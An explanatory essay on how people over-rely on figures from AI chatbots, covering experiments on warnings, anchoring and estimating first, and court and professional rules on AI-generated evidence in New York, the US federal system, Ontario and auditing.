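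The disclaimer worked better on the other two questions, which were logic problems from a law school admission test. It reduced how often people followed harmful advice from 56% to 44% and raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). It may have helped less with the jars because the researchers had asked people not to use outside sources, so they could check the advice only by looking at the photograph again, whereas the logic problems gave them an argument to reread.

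Before seeing the advice, people's estimates of the jars were off by 45.7% on average, and afterwards by 47.0%. If everyone had submitted the closer of their first estimate and the advice, the average error would have been 29.0%. People can't achieve that just by following less advice, because they also have to recognise when the advice is better than their own estimate.

### General and targeted warnings

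Later research on general warnings is mostly discouraging. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. They also cite a 2025 study by Spearing and colleagues in which discrediting AI as a source of information made participants trust it less in general, but its specific false claims influenced them about as much as before.

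A warning that appears with every answer can't help readers separate good figures from bad ones. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's figures are wrong. After a universal warning, each figure still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the warning instead appeared with 80% of the wrong figures and 10% of the right ones, a figure with a warning would have a 47% chance of being wrong:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47

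A figure without a warning would have only about a 2% chance.

Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a fixed disclaimer, as they do with repeated false alarms. Their participants saw it with only four answers, so the experiment couldn't test this.

More specific information has worked better. In a 2023 study that Blanchard and colleagues review, people caught more of an AI system's errors after reading descriptions of where it tended to fail. In a 2025 study, citing sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations increased their reliance on both right and wrong answers. Telling people that no data exist for a question has also changed what they do, although Blanchard and colleagues doubt that an organisation's own chatbot would tell them so.

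### When a chatbot reduces anchoring

A chatbot can also protect people from a bad number by giving them a better one. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an online experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT). In August 2025, 3,793 adults in the UK and the US said whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below a given figure, then estimated the number. The figure was 100 for half of them and 50,000 for the other half, and participants were told it was random. The correct answer is about 9,900.

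Among people without AI, the high anchor raised the median estimate by 24,000, which gives an anchoring index of 24,000 / 49,900, or about 0.48. Among those who saw AI advice by default, it raised the median by only 2,000, for an index of 0.04.

The reduction is large, probably because the chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could give both halves of the group roughly the right answer. The number of American births is a widely published official statistic. If the chatbot had invented a figure of 30,000 and everyone had copied it, the index would have fallen to zero even though the estimates were three times too high.

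Only 70% of those assigned to see advice by default finished the survey, compared with 94% of those without AI, partly because the advice group had to wait for the chatbot's replies. Those who stayed may have been more patient or keener on AI. The exact size of the reduction is therefore uncertain, though dropout is unlikely to account for all of it.

The chatbot's effect on other biases varied. In one scenario, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and were then offered a better venue for free. Those who had paid $300 for the room were more likely to keep it than those who had paid $30, by 29 percentage points without AI and by 16 points with AI advice shown. In another scenario, BIT added a poor-value magazine subscription to make an expensive one look attractive. This made the expensive one more attractive to people who saw the chatbot's advice, but not to people without AI. When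 BIT tried it out, the chatbot could recognise the trick and still recommend the expensive subscription.

Another group used a version of the chatbot that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers, but this didn't significantly reduce how much the money already spent influenced them. When BIT took the chatbots away and posed similar problems about past spending and poor-value options, the groups no longer differed. People seem to have benefited from the chatbot's particular answers without learning to avoid the bias.

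### Writing down an estimate first

Everyone in the jar experiment wrote down an estimate before seeing any advice, which gave them a record of what they thought without it. A warning can't provide that record. Someone who writes down that 70% of exporters insure their shipments, reads 47% in a chatbot's answer and settles on 50% can see that they moved 20 of the 23 points toward the chatbot's figure. Readers can also use the size of the gap between their estimate and the chatbot's to decide which of its figures to check first.

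People often follow advice even after writing down their own estimate. Across all versions of the jar advice, people moved at least slightly towards it in 80% of cases, went more than halfway in 61% and adopted it almost completely in 33%. Bo and colleagues believe that people rely on advice more when it appears together with the question. But every group in the experiment made a first estimate, so the effect of that step is unknown.

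Some indirect evidence supports estimating first. In *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, Wilbur (2026) reports that the Canadian judge Peter Lauwers cites a 2025 MIT study in which people who started with AI often couldn't explain their answers minutes later. Lauwers has noticed the same thing when questioning lawyers in court. However, the study was about writing essays, and explaining an answer is different from estimating a number well.

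Estimating first could also do harm, because people may anchor on their own number. The students in Osaka, who estimated before they saw any advice, gave their peers' numbers too little weight. Estimating first is therefore safest for people who know something about the subject and can look up the figure if their estimate differs from the one they are given.

### Telling people how accurate the adviser is

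In the sports experiments, putting a range around a figure didn't make people warier of random advice. Nguyen (2026), in *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, registered a trial to test the effect of putting a range around the adviser's track record instead. The plan is for 300 people to estimate the calories in photographed meals, see an AI system's estimates and revise their own.

| Group | What people read about the AI's accuracy |
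|---|---|
| 50 people | Nothing |
| 125 people | Accurate in 80 of 100 test cases |
| 125 people | Accurate in 65 to 95 of 100 cases, with no more precise figure available |

An estimate counts as accurate if it is within 15% of the true value. Both statements have the same midpoint, so any difference between those two groups should come from the uncertainty about the record. Nguyen predicts that people who dislike unknown odds will rely on the AI less when they see the range, and that people who like unknown odds will rely on it more. The trial is due to run until 31 December 2026 and has no results yet. Nguyen warns that the sample will be too small to rule out a difference if the trial finds none.

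Such statements suit a system that does one job, because testers can score it on similar meals. A general chatbot has no single accuracy rate that covers every kind of question. Even a true accuracy rate can mislead if the questions change, as they did in the study Collins discusses.

### Disclosure and a hearing in New York

In the Weber case, where an expert had used Copilot, the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York, ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it. A Frye hearing should follow, in which the side offering the evidence has to show that its method is generally accepted. The judge decides how extensive the hearing should be.

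As an example of what such a hearing involves, the court pointed to an earlier criminal case about DNA software, in which witnesses had explained the program's formulas and cited peer-reviewed articles about it. Owen Weber's expert insisted that people in the field generally accepted Copilot for writing expert reports, but couldn't name a publication to support this.

If the rule had applied to the expert, the Copilot problem would have come up before he testified. It may not have applied, because it covers evidence "generated by" AI, and the court defines material that someone prepared with AI's help as a separate category. A calculation that a person did and Copilot only checked could fall into either category. The duty also belongs to the lawyer, who may not know what software the expert used. And a hearing about Copilot wouldn't have corrected the expert's larger error, the wrong start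 date. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, because it came from a trial-level court.

### The stalled federal rule

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that requirement extends to any AI the expert used. The rule doesn't cover witnesses who aren't experts. In an example reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

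When a party offers AI output without an expert, a proposed Rule 707 would apply much the same standard. The latest draft is in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman. The party would have to notify the other side in advance and show that the output rests on sufficient data and a reliable method, correctly applied. Except in unusual cases, the party would still need to call an expert to explain the system. Under a draft note, judges should also look at what records the system keeps and "whether the output can be reproduced or audited".

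A witness who simply read out Copilot's $949,070.97 could hardly meet that standard. But the rule wouldn't have applied to the Weber figures, because Owen had an expert and the case was in a state court. It also wouldn't have affected the VA's contract values or the consulting firms' reports, since nobody had offered them as evidence.

The rule isn't in force and may never be. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the US Justice Department argued that the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already cover AI evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it.

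Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

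### Ontario and the missing prompt

Draft rules in Ontario, Canada, address more directly what went wrong in the Weber case. Wilbur reports that a judge could ask the party offering AI-generated evidence to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to show that the result is valid. Lawyers could keep their prompts private, since these may reveal their strategy, but the judge could then refuse the evidence. Under these rules, a judge would have had good reason to exclude any figure that came from Copilot, because Owen's expert couldn't remember what he had typed.

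According to Lauwers, who chairs the committee that wrote the draft, asking an AI to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues can give a materially different result from asking about the employee's lack of productivity. A lawyer who includes a hoped-for damages figure in the prompt could influence the answer in the same way, and the other side could spot this only by reading the prompt.

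The committee sent the draft to the province's attorney general and expected revised wording in November 2026. The draft's effect will depend partly on whether lawyers comply. Ontario already requires them to certify their citations, yet Lauwers says invented citations are still among the most common AI problems in appeals.

### Standards for auditors, actuaries and medical researchers

Some professions had rules on traceable figures long before chatbots. International Standard on Auditing 230 requires audit teams to keep records that would let an experienced auditor from outside the team understand what the team did, what evidence it found and what it concluded. Under Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41, actuaries in the United States should describe their data, assumptions and methods clearly enough for another qualified actuary to judge whether the work is reasonable. Citing a chatbot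 as the only source of a figure would not meet either standard.

KPMG, EY and PwC all carry out audits, but the auditing standard doesn't cover their reports on customer service, loyalty points or electric cars. An audit-style file for PwC's report would have linked the report's figure for charging points in China to the cited source, but a reviewer would have had to open that source to see that its figure was much lower.

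Under the TRIPOD+AI guideline (2024), researchers who publish a medical prediction model should describe the patients whose data they used and report how well the model performed. The guideline doesn't apply to a doctor who asks a general chatbot for a patient's risk of a blood clot, so it doesn't require anyone to record the source if the doctor writes the chatbot's estimate in the patient's notes.

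### The cost of checking

Careful reading takes time, and people don't always accept the delay. In the jar experiment, people who had to work out the unstated answer spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first estimate, as those who saw plain advice. In BIT's experiment, the median time to finish rose from about 6 minutes without AI to almost 10 with advice shown by default, and many people gave up.

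Checking every figure in a long report could take longer than many people would need to write the report themselves. Clarethium counted 33 figures per thousand words with one prompt. At that rate, a 5,000-word report would contain 165 figures, and checking them at three minutes each would take more than eight hours.

It makes sense to first check the figures that someone will act on. If a figure has a 20% chance of being badly wrong, and acting on it would then waste $5,000, the expected loss is $1,000, which easily justifies half an hour of checking. If a paragraph doesn't need a figure, deleting it takes less time than checking it.

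Disclosing the use of AI doesn't reduce this work. The EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to make AI-generated content identifiable, but labeling a report as partly AI-written doesn't show which of the 165 figures came from a model or what any of them is based on. A Canadian tribunal was stricter in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Blanchard and colleagues describe, and held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. That gives companies a reason to check their chatbots' answers, but a customer who wants to check a figure still needs to know which document and page it came from, or that it has no source.
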